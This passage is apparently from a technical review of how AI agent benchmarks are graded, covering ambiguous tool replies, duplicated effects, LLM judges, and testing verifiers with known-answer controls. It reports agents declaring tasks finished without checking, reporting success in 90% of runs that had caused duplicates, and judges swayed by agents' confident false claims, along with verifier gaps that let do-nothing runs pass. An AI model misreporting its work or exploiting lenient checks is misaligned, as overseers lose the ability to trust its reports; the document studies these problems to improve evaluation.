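AGIBenchmark tests for this kind of luck in the 12 of its 24 tasks that require a change to a system. In each one, the first call to a chosen operation, such as a refund or a booking, returns a status like "submitted" or "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed. Each model attempts the task twice, once when the operation took effect and once when it did not. The reply is identical both times, including any request number, so the agent can find out what happened only by checking with a tool that every task provides. Later calls to the operation work normally.

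| What the agent does next | Operation took effect | Operation did not take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call without looking | Duplicate | Correct |
| Carries on as if the call had worked | Correct | Change missing |
| Looks, then repeats the call only if necessary | Correct | Correct |

When the reply was unclear, the fifteen open-weight models completed 67 of 180 runs in which the operation had taken effect and 14 of 180 in which it had not. In matched runs with a clear reply, they completed 70 of 180. A benchmark that included only cases where the operation took effect would therefore have shown that unclear replies do almost no harm. The two strongest models, a coding version of Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when the reply was clear. When it was unclear, they completed 11 and 12 of 24 runs, respectively, across both cases.

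The unclear reply occurred in 310 of the 360 runs, since some agents never reached the operation. In 235 of the 310, Zhu and colleagues found neither a successful query of the affected record nor a successful related retry, but the agents still submitted their work as finished in 214 of them. Of the 235 runs, the operation had taken effect in 119, and agents reached the goal in 52 of these. They reached it in none of the 116 where the operation had not taken effect. The zero is unsurprising, because a missing change stays missing unless the agent makes another call. The size of the group is more informative, since the 235 runs make up about three quarters of the 310. In another 63 runs the agent checked the record before retrying, and in 12 it retried before checking.

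Zhu and colleagues added the split by world and the follow-up analysis after planning the study, and each model ran each task only once per world. The gap between 67 and 14 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the results may not apply to stronger models.

It is hard to count how often agents check the affected record. An earlier count looked only for the name of a suitable lookup tool and found 60 runs with a check. Matching each query to the affected record gave 63, but only 48 runs appear in both counts, partly because some agents had looked up a different record. Trajectory scoring should therefore examine a query's arguments as well as the tool's name.

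### Duplicated effects and late requests

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested stronger models on a similar problem. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and some tasks span several of them. One task, a software fix, needs about ten changes across five services. The agent usually gets a timeout or a server error instead of a "pending" status. The grader reads a ledger of every effect during the run, so it counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, which a comparison of final balances would miss.

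When the request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of runs. When it had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. These results are far better than AGIBenchmark's, probably in part because the models are stronger. A timeout is also a clearer warning than "submitted", and LIMBO instructs agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

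The same frontier models duplicated the change in most runs where a lookup could not help because either the timed-out request was still on its way or the network had delivered one request twice.

Li proves that no amount of looking can solve the problem of late requests in general. Suppose the refund call times out at time t₀, and compare two worlds. In one, the request is lost. In the other, the payment service carries it out at t₀ + δ. New refunds take a time λ to appear in the list of refunds. Until t₀ + δ + λ, every lookup gives the same result in both worlds. An agent that always completes the task in the first world must repeat the refund by some time t₀ + T. If

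δ > T + λ,

it has seen nothing different in the second world by then, so it repeats the refund there too, and the customer receives 138 dollars.

Waiting before the lookup helps if the delay has a known limit. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a program that waited at least two minutes before checking and retrying produced exactly one effect in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

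A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with each label, so the agent can safely repeat a request with the same label. When Li let every tool whose changes are unsafe to repeat accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent sent its first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

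A tool's interface can determine the score. All six frontier models duplicated 74 or 75% of the doubly delivered requests, so those runs lowered every model's score without separating the models. Late requests did separate them, because an agent can avoid a duplicate by asking a person. Duplicate rates for these requests ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. A task with late requests but no keys is a partial task, and its verifier should accept a justified handover.

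A lookup tool that cannot show pending requests may lead models to duplicate more changes. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated 28% of changes when they had an up-to-date list that omitted pending requests, compared with 13% when they had no way to look. They usually trusted the list when they had one, whereas without it they asked the simulated operator in 87% of runs.

The harness can also create duplicates. Many programs automatically repeat a call that times out, without telling the model. Adding such retries cut the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%. Benchmark authors should switch off these retries, or at least log them, to avoid blaming the agent for duplicates it didn't cause.

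The verifier also has to wait for late requests, so LIMBO lets every pending request finish before grading. A verifier that checked the payment service as soon as the agent stopped could find one refund of 69 dollars and pass a run that ends with two. The agent's report can't replace this check, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment.

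### Benchmarks built on real services

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of these tools. Several benchmarks use MCP to test agents on real services. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2026) mainly tests whether agents can combine tools from different servers. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) tests longer sequences of changes in well-known applications such as Notion and GitHub. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) generates tasks automatically from any set of servers.

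| | MCP-Bench | MCPMark | DynamicMCPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 28 live servers with 250 tools | Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser | 121 live servers |
| Tasks | 104 | 127 | 1,845, of which 750 form the main test |
| Tasks that span servers | 48 | None | 29% of the 1,845 |
| Isolation and reset | Agents call the live servers | Each task starts from a prepared state, which the benchmark restores afterwards | Agents receive recorded results |
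| Grading | Rules for valid calls, and a model judge for the rest | A script checks the final state | A program looks for required calls and values |
| Best result in the original study | GPT-5, 0.749 out of 1 | GPT-5, 52.6% on a single attempt | Qwen3.7-Max, 51.2% in all three attempts |

A language model creates tasks for MCP-Bench by finding chains in which one tool's output can serve as another's input. It then rewrites each task as a vague request that names no tools. The agent also has access to ten irrelevant servers, which add over 100 tools. In one task, a researcher studying drug resistance in melanoma asks for influential papers, active trials and reports of side effects, and the agent has to combine a paper-search server with a biomedical one. The task tests coordination but changes nothing in either system, so the verifier has no end states to compare.

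GPT-5's overall score on MCP-Bench was about the same for single-server and multi-server tasks, 0.749 and 0.750, while the score of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.438 to 0.415. The overall score overstates how well all the models perform, because it includes the share of calls with a valid tool name and format, which is high even for weak models. The judge's rating for fulfilling the task was only 0.677 for GPT-5 and 0.261 for Llama.

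MCPMark's verifier is closer to what a cross-system task needs. An expert working with language-model agents spends three to five hours on each task. The expert completes the task, then edits the final state to confirm that the checking script distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones. The scripts average 210 lines. The same approach could check several systems at once, but each of the 127 tasks uses only one system.

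GPT-5 completed 76% of MCPMark's PostgreSQL tasks but only 42% of its Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because developers can collect training data more easily for local software such as PostgreSQL than for remote services such as Notion. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 33.9% of tasks.

Newer models have probably overtaken these scores. In June 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported a score of 81.1 for its Kimi K2.7-Code model on MCPMark-Verified, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks model results. MCPMark-Verified is a different version of the benchmark, so an exact comparison with GPT-5's score would be unreliable. On MCP-Atlas, another benchmark that uses real MCP servers, Scale AI reports a top pass rate of 83.6%.

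### Live services and drift

Wu and colleagues favor real services, arguing that simulations such as AppWorld rely on custom interfaces that don't behave like production systems. MCPMark tests agents on the same interfaces they would use in deployment. But real services change over time, so the benchmark's stored answers go out of date.

Kamiński and colleagues measured this drift by repeating the calls from 246 recorded solutions on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed and could be compared, 33% gave the same result as before. Almost all the others returned something different, and 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data. A further 320 calls failed for unclear reasons. Results stayed the same for 90% of calls to developer tools but only 19% of calls to science and health services, so stored answers would penalise agents more on some subjects than on others.

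DynamicMCPBench uses effect-based scoring, which checks what the agent did instead of comparing its answer with a stored one. An agent first achieves a goal on the live servers. A language model then turns the successful run into a list of checkpoints, such as a tool call with certain arguments or a value that must appear in a result. In one task, the user asks for a comparison of Apple, Microsoft and Google shares. The agent has to request a year of price history, using either of two tools, but the checkpoint doesn't specify the prices. Tasks can also forbid certain actions, and they require a particular order only where one step depends on another.

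During scoring, the benchmark returns the recorded results, so every model gets the same data. However, a call with no close match in the recording returns an error, even if it would have worked on the live service. The checkpoints are also less flexible than the word "effect" suggests. Of those that require a tool call, 84.5% accept only one tool, so in practice much of the scoring is a looser form of call matching.

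The scorer therefore rejects a lot of correct work. When people reviewed one model's results, they confirmed 95% of the passes but would have passed 230 of the 461 failures. Overall, they accepted 74% of the results, while the scorer accepted 53%. In 104 of the 750 tasks, even the recorded solution missed at least one of its own checkpoints. Leaving these tasks out raised every model's score by about six percentage points but did not change the ranking. The published scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they succeed.

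The author can also handle drift by recomputing the ground truth at run time with a reference program, but timing can still cause errors. If the shop raises its deduction to 15% after the agent correctly refunds 69 dollars but before the program runs, the program returns 66 and the verifier rejects the refund. To catch such cases, the author can compute the answer before and after the agent's run and repeat the run if the two answers differ.

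The author can also compute the answer from the tool results the agent received, which preserve the values at the time. This check alone would pass an agent that looked up the wrong order and calculated its refund correctly. An effect-based checkpoint that requires a lookup of O-17 would catch that mistake.

Simulated services change only when their author changes them, and the author can decide whether a refund request that timed out went through. Testers can't normally make a real payment service lose a refund, so tests that hide the true state from the agent are much easier to build in simulation. For tasks that change data across several systems, a sensible suite would use simulated services for most tests and a smaller set of resettable real services to check whether the results carry over.

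## Language models as judges

A program can easily check whether the refund for O-17 is 69 dollars, but not whether the agent explained properly why the customer is keeping the shirt. A search for the words "final sale" would reject a good explanation in other words. It would also accept "the shirt isn't final sale, so it's on its way back". Research summaries and the layout of a slide deck are similarly hard to check. For such outcomes, benchmark authors often use a model judge, a language model that reads evidence about a run and returns a verdict. There are three common methods:

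- With a rubric, the judge answers a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "The message says why the customer is keeping the shirt."
- With atomic claims, the judge checks the agent's answer against short factual statements, one at a time.
- With an inferred state, a model works out from the transcript what the environment should now contain, and a judge compares this with the expected state.

### Atomic claims in MCP-Atlas

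*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses atomic claims to grade 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers, with an average of 4.7 claims per task. The judge sees one claim and the agent's final answer, and scores the claim 1 if the answer covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. The task's coverage is the average of these scores, and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75. The tool calls don't affect the score, so an agent can find the facts by any method.

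For O-17, the claims might be that the headphones refund is 54 dollars, the cable refund is 15 dollars, the total is 69 dollars, and the shirt is final sale. An agent that wrongly takes 10% off both items reports 54, 13.50 and 67.50 dollars. The judge's instructions accept numbers within 5%, so 67.50 probably counts as 69. The agent satisfies three of the four claims and passes with 0.75 coverage. An agent that refunded nothing but reported the right amounts would also pass. Atomic claims therefore suit questions with factual answers better than tasks that change something.

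### Inferring the state from the transcript

The main argument for judges is cost. A simulated environment with a real database takes a lot of work, and AppWorld's took 14 months. In February 2026, Chuang and colleagues at PayPal proposed a cheaper method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, in which language models replace the database and the tools:

1. The author writes a scenario that contains the user's goal, facts about the user, the initial state, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent.
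2. One model plays the user, and others play the tools.
3. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker rereads the whole interaction so far and writes down the current state. It records a change only if the tool reported success.
4. At the end, a judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault.

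A language-model judge needs a correct specification as much as a program does. In one scenario, a customer with a balance of 100 dollars wants to see white running shoes she can afford. She adds 200 dollars whenever her balance is too low, and she doesn't want to buy anything yet. The expected final state is a balance of 300 dollars and no purchases. The scenario also includes a rule for the judge that the agent shouldn't show her any shoes, because the only suitable pair costs 139 dollars and she has 100. But she can afford that pair once she has added the money, so a judge that applied the rule literally would fail an agent for doing what she seems to want.

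The simulation seems fairly reliable. The simulated tools invented information in 1.3% of runs and the simulated user in 0.7%. People who checked 50 of the state tracker's updates found 92% correct. The choice of judge matters more. When Chuang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead of an OpenAI model, the scores of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. The method can therefore help a company compare agents before it has built the real system, but the scores are a poor estimate of how often an agent succeeds.

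### What agreement with people can show

Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time. Two experts labelled 50 conversations. Agreement among both experts and the judge was 94.7% on whether the tools had invented something, 94.7% on whether the user had, and 82.7% on the most important question, whether the agent reached the goal. These figures average 90.7%, which may be the basis for the claim of more than 90%.

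Raw agreement can also be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 80% of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an extreme example. A program and a judge each checked whether agents' answers rested on their tool results, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the program accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance. Kappa was therefore only 0.09.

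Even a high kappa would not make the judge an independent check, because the people and the judge read the same transcript. Suppose the shop's return tool reports a refund of 69 dollars but does not save it. The state tracker records the refund, the judge passes the run, and a person who reads the conversation agrees with both. Only a database would show that the customer received no money, and Proxy State-Based Evaluation does not have one. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that by "verifiable" they mean structured and auditable, not checked against a deterministic ground truth.

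Advani compared judges' verdicts with a database on τ²-bench. Five models had to distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. Each model's score was the probability that it found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58, or 0.63 if it also had the full task specification, so missing information about the task was not the main problem. The judges tended to believe confident language. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

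### An audit of the MCP-Atlas judge

A judge can also be tested on answers whose correctness the tester already knows. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this for MCP-Atlas in November 2026, as part of a wider audit of benchmark verifiers. They ran its judge on 500 tasks:

| What the judge received | Correct response | Tasks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
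| A correct paraphrase of the reference | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% away from the reference | Accept, since the tolerance is 5% | 100 |
| Numbers 6% away from the reference | Reject | 40 |
| The same input twice, at temperature zero | Give the same verdict both times | 72 |

Some of these errors would not change a task's result, because an agent can pass with a coverage of 0.75. But the judge misapplied its numerical rule in both directions, which a program would not do. A better design would have the judge find the relevant number x in the answer and a program test whether x is within 5% of the reference value c (|x − c| ≤ 0.05|c|).

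Random changes in the judge's verdicts partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but errors from rejecting paraphrases do not, and they could favour agents whose wording happens to resemble the claims.

The choice of judge also affects scores here. When Bandi and colleagues had three models grade the same answers from 20 agents, the average pass rate ranged from 62.3% with GPT-5.4 as judge to 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth, depending on the judge. Bandi and colleagues therefore advise against giving much weight to small differences near the top of their leaderboard.

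### Judges that inspect the work

A judge may do better if it can open the agent's files and query the environment. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 rubric criteria. Two bankers examined the original files and judged every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa = 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the rest. These labels are stronger evidence than labels based on a transcript because the bankers saw the work itself.

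The study compared four verifiers, all using Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated the comparison on 396 criteria from a personal-productivity environment with messages and calendars. According to the human labels, the agents met 160 of these criteria and missed 236. The last two columns are averages over three rounds of grading.

| Verifier | What it inspects | Banking errors | Productivity errors | Met criteria rejected (of 160) | Missed criteria accepted (of 236) |
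|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools in the agent's environment | 9.2% | 5.3% | 6 | 15 |
| AutoRubric | The trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% | 7 | 23 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | 80 | 6 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | 30 | 49 |

Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, a judge that is itself an agent. It chooses what to open and which tests to run, and works on a copy of the files so that it can't change the original. Archipelago did almost as well as Gandalf on banking but rejected half of the criteria that the productivity agents had met. Those criteria often depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, which extracted text may not show. AutoRubric did well on productivity without seeing the final state, presumably because the trajectory records such actions. Its banking errors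 were highest, at 17%, for visual presentation, which no single tool call shows.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem on phones. Judges rejected successful runs when the change, such as the deletion of a database item, was not visible on screen.

On the banking tasks, Gandalf wrongly rejected 111 of the 1,633 criteria that agents had met (7%) and wrongly accepted 115 of the 831 that they had missed (14%). Agent-as-a-Judge wrongly rejected 159 (10%) and wrongly accepted 296 (36%). When Dücker and colleagues ran Gandalf on GPT-6.1 Sol instead, wrong acceptances fell to about 22 but wrong rejections rose to about 266. Its F1, a measure of overall accuracy, fell only from 0.864 to 0.849. Benchmark authors should publish both error rates, because two judges with similar overall scores can err in opposite directions.

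Inspecting the work can be inexpensive. Grading the 24 banking runs once with Gandalf cost about $10, less than the $14 spent producing them. AutoRubric cost $81 because it resends the whole trajectory for every criterion.

But a judge with access to the evidence may still not follow it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an agent had moved customer data correctly. It counted the new rows, checked their identifiers, compared individual records, and found everything correct. Its input also included a claim that an expert had found the run to be a failure. The judge deferred to the expert and failed the run with a stated confidence of 0.7, whereas a program that made the same checks would have passed it.

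### Dividing the work between programs and judges

The best arrangement is for programs to decide everything the state can show, and for judges to decide only what remains:

| Question about O-17 | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the customer get 54 dollars for the headphones and 15 for the cable? | Program | Database |
| Is the shirt's record unchanged? | Program | Database |
| Did the agent read the policy before issuing a refund? | Program | Tool log |
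| Does the message explain properly why the customer is keeping the shirt? | Judge | Message and verified facts |

Leaving all four questions to a judge would add unnecessary errors. If the judge had Gandalf's banking error rate of 9.2% on each question and its errors were independent, it would answer all four correctly in about 68% of runs (0.908⁴).

The judge should also be unable to overrule the programs. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle in Veritas, a system in which a coding agent writes a verifier program for each task. If the database can show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier must rely on the database, because the transcript is the easiest evidence for an agent to fake. In one τ²-bench task, a bank's agent has to verify a customer's identity and record the verification. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed the call that creates the record.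 A verifier written without the database rule still passed the run, because the customer had given her date of birth in the conversation. The Veritas verifier failed the run because it found no record in the database.

Leaving out judges altogether also has a drawback. τ²-bench includes statements about the conversation for a model to judge, but Zhang and colleagues found that these statements don't count towards the score in any of the 146 airline and banking tasks they examined. An agent may therefore give a poor explanation without losing points.

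The question given to a judge should be as narrow as possible. For O-17, the harness can wait until the programs have passed the run, then give the judge the verified facts: refunds of 54 and 15 dollars, and a final-sale shirt that the customer keeps. The judge then has to decide only whether the message conveys those facts accurately and gives the reason. The author can ask the judge twice and send the run to a person if the answers differ, though this won't catch a mistake the judge makes both times.

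## Testing the verifier

A verifier is a program, so its author can test it by running it on inputs whose correct output is already known. Each input is a finished run, and the correct output is "pass" or "fail". Testers call such a run a known-answer control.

Zhang and colleagues needed controls of this kind for Veritas, their system for writing verifiers automatically. They planned to compare its verdicts with those of published benchmarks, and first had to find out which published verdicts they could trust. Their certification method starts from a task's reference solution and produces four kinds of run:

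- The reference solution itself must pass.
- A no-op, in which the agent changes nothing, must fail.
- A near-miss leaves out one step or moves one argument to a neighbouring value, and must fail.
- An equivalent adds something harmless, such as an extra lookup, and must pass.

Suppose a customer asks to return the headphones and the cable from O-17. The reference solution looks up the order and the policy, then refunds 54 and 15 dollars. The verifier makes four checks:

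1. The headphones refund is 54 dollars.
2. The cable refund is 15 dollars.
3. Nothing else in the database has changed.
4. The agent read the policy before the first refund.

| Run | Kind | Intended verdict | Checks it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference solution | Reference | Pass | None |
| Does nothing | No-op | Fail | 1 and 2 |
| Leaves out the cable | Near-miss | Fail | 2 |
| Refunds 55 dollars for the headphones | Near-miss | Fail | 1 |
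| Returns the shirt instead of the cable | Near-miss | Fail | 2 and 3 |
| Never reads the policy | Near-miss | Fail | 4 |
| Never looks up the order | Near-miss | Fail | None |
| Looks up the order twice | Equivalent | Pass | None |

Zhang and colleagues then apply five gates:

1. The verifier accepts the reference solution in the tester's own environment.
2. The verifier accepts at least one run and rejects at least one. This exposes a verifier that always gives the same verdict.
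3. If the tester deletes any one check from the verifier, at least one run exposes the deletion.
4. The tester examines every unexpected verdict by hand and decides whether the run or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The O-17 set passes the first two gates but fails the third. Deleting check 1, 2 or 4 lets a near-miss pass, but deleting check 3 changes no verdict, because the only run that fails it also fails check 2. So these runs can't show whether the verifier catches unwanted changes to the rest of the database. Leaving out steps and changing arguments never produces a run with an extra action, so the author has to write one, such as a run that returns both items correctly and also refunds the shirt.

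The fourth gate applies to the run that never looks up the order. The author meant this run to fail, but the verifier passes it. If the shop's rules require the lookup, the verifier needs a fifth check. Otherwise, the author should relabel the run as correct, because the stored calls already contain the item numbers. The fifth gate would catch a verifier that sometimes reads the database before a slow refund appears.

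### Results on published benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran such controls on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. On 89 tasks, the official verifier gave the right verdict on every run. On another 33, it rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss. For the average task in this group, it caught only 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skips a step or gets a value slightly wrong would pass about half the time.

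In the other 24 tasks, all from the airline domain, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. Only one of these tasks has any other check, so the agent gets full marks on the remaining 23. The original τ-bench had the same fault, which let a do-nothing agent pass 38% of its airline tasks.

None of the verifiers rejected an equivalent solution. This is weak evidence that they accept all correct work, because the equivalent solutions differed from the reference solution only in harmless additions, and none reached the goal by a different route.

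Zhang and colleagues adapted their tests to the verifiers of other benchmarks. Agents' Last Exam has a separate evaluation program for each of its tasks, which include data analysis and option pricing. A language model read about 43,000 lines of this code for 82 tasks and reported 723 possible faults. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 remained. The researchers then built test runs for 70 of these and confirmed 36 faults, affecting 27 tasks. Two reports were wrong, and most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' environment.

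One faulty evaluator compares five totals after a transfer of customer data but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. It gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules computing jobs. Of the 158 reports that remained, 91 described overly lenient evaluators and 29 described overly strict ones.

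Zhang and colleagues also used known-answer controls to test the model that wrote the reports. They gave it one correct verifier and one with a planted fault. It reported no fault in the correct verifier and found the planted fault in the other.

DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, had the strongest official verifiers the researchers examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from each correct solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks an incomplete solution still got full marks. When they removed single lines instead, this happened on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation. They therefore reported only the result for blocks.

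The results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, show why the fourth gate matters. Zhang and colleagues excluded half of its 66 tasks because the environment did not build or the reference solution did not pass in their setup. For the other 33, they cut the reference script short or damaged one of its output files, which produced 133 altered results. The official tests accepted 44 of them. On inspection, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, and the other ten, from six tasks, broke a requirement that the tests did not check. Counting all 44 as false acceptances would have overstated the number of false acceptances more than fourfold.

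Known-answer controls also work for model judges. In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out physics research projects, a program checks their numerical results, and a judge grades their papers against a rubric. For 33 of the 56 tasks, the judge also graded the task authors' own papers or manuscripts, which scored 96.2% on average. A low score would have suggested that the rubric required work even the experts had not done. Testing whether the judge is too lenient would also require giving it papers with deliberate mistakes.

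### Injecting faults into the scorer

Deleting a check, as in the third gate, is a simple case of fault injection, in which the tester puts a known fault into a program and sees whether the tests detect it. Chen applied fault injection to τ-bench's scoring function, using eight checks. Five are invariants that must hold for every task, and three are controls with known answers.

| Check | What should happen |
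|---|---|
| Invariant 1 | Scoring a run does not change the state |
| Invariant 2 | Scoring the same run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| Invariant 3 | The order in which the scorer processes runs does not affect their verdicts |
| Invariant 4 | If the scorer hits an error, it restores the state and reports the error |
| Invariant 5 | After the session ends, the environment still holds the agent's final state and the record contains no added actions |
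| Control 1 | A run that does nothing fails, as does one that gives the required reply without making the required changes |
| Control 2 | The reference solution passes |
| Control 3 | A reply with an accepted alternative spelling passes |

Chen wrote 21 faulty scorers in seven classes. Scorers in one class pass every run, those in another ignore the database, and those in a third let the result of one run affect the next. Chen tried each scorer on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for 63 cases in all. In six cases, separate tests could not distinguish the faulty scorer's behaviour from the correct one's. The eight checks detected 54 of the other 57 and did not flag the correct scorer.

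The three misses involved the same fault in each domain, a scorer that suppresses its own errors. The test for invariant 4 causes an error and then checks how the scorer responds. When the scorer suppressed the error, the test recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A test that deliberately causes an error should therefore fail if no error appears.

Chen's basic set of checks, made from simpler versions of the same tests, detected 34 of the 57 faults. The full set took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long to run and detected 20 more. Nine of those involved the order of scoring, six involved errors during scoring, and five involved alternative spellings. Invariant 5 detects the contamination that had corrupted Chen's own τ-bench results, but other checks also caught every injected fault it caught.

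None of the eight checks detected that τ-bench's text check accepts 690 when the required number is 69. The controls included correct replies and clearly wrong runs, but no reply that was almost right. A near-miss in which the agent tells the customer "690 dollars" would have revealed the fault, so an author should add near-misses to Chen's checks.

Because Chen wrote the faults, the detection rate of 54 out of 57 may not apply to faults that nobody has thought of. Chen's faults do seem realistic, since two of them imitated real versions of τ-bench's code and set off the same alarms as those versions.

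### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A verifier can give the right verdicts on every control while the benchmark around it is faulty. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers the whole benchmark in three parts:

- Task validity covers the tools, the environment and the setup. The author should state tool versions, clear leftover data between tasks, freeze the environment at release, and provide a program that solves each task. Surprising results in trial runs also need inspection.
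- Outcome validity depends on the type of verifier. When it compares states, the target has to include every acceptable state, and the comparison has to cover data that should not change. A text check has to handle words such as "not" and reject an agent that lists every possible answer. A model judge needs evidence that it is accurate and consistent.
- Reporting covers what the developers publish, including the code, known faults and their estimated effect, statistical uncertainty, and the scores of trivial agents.

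Zhu and colleagues gave ten benchmarks one point for each item they satisfied. On the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they publish the results as percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 100 | 100 | 69 |
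| GAIA | General assistance | 100 | 60 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 50 | 100 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Desktop control | 67 | 80 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 50 | 80 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 50 | 100 | 31 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 60 | 46 |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| KernelBench | GPU programming | 0 | 80 | 54 |

All ten lost points for reporting. The percentages are a poor guide to how much a fault distorts a benchmark's scores, because every item counts equally. For example, τ-bench has full marks for task validity, although Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the fact that agents can pass some of its tasks by doing nothing as a failure of task validity. A single fault can also have a large effect. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage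 points.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, in which agents try to exploit real-world vulnerabilities in web applications. For one type of attack, the verifier searched the database's log for a particular command. The command could appear there without having run, which had inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues noticed a second fault because agents kept passing one kind of task. Benchmark designers should therefore investigate suspiciously high scores as well as low ones.

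### Checking failures by hand

Controls cover the mistakes an author can think of, but real agents make others and find correct solutions that nobody expected. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of website and desktop program use had marked as failures.

Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed.

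| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In total, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. One WebArena agent correctly listed the five books a task asked for and was still marked as failing. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

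The results for individual benchmarks are much less certain. WorkArena, which tests the use of company software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but the same statistical method gives an upper limit of about 14% for the true rate. The measured error rate also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that every model and group reviewed, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

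The effect on a benchmark's score depends on how many runs fail. Suppose an agent scores 60% and the overall rates apply to its failures. Accepting the correct work among them would add about 4.3 percentage points, and leaving out the broken tasks would bring the score to about 65.5%. The true score could still be below 60%, because Dong and colleagues examined only failures and could not estimate how often the benchmarks accept wrong work.

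False rejections matter most on hard benchmarks, where few runs pass. Task authors and reviewers checked all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs on FrontierPhysics and found nine that the verifier had wrongly rejected. Correcting these errors raised passes from 25 to 34 and the success rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

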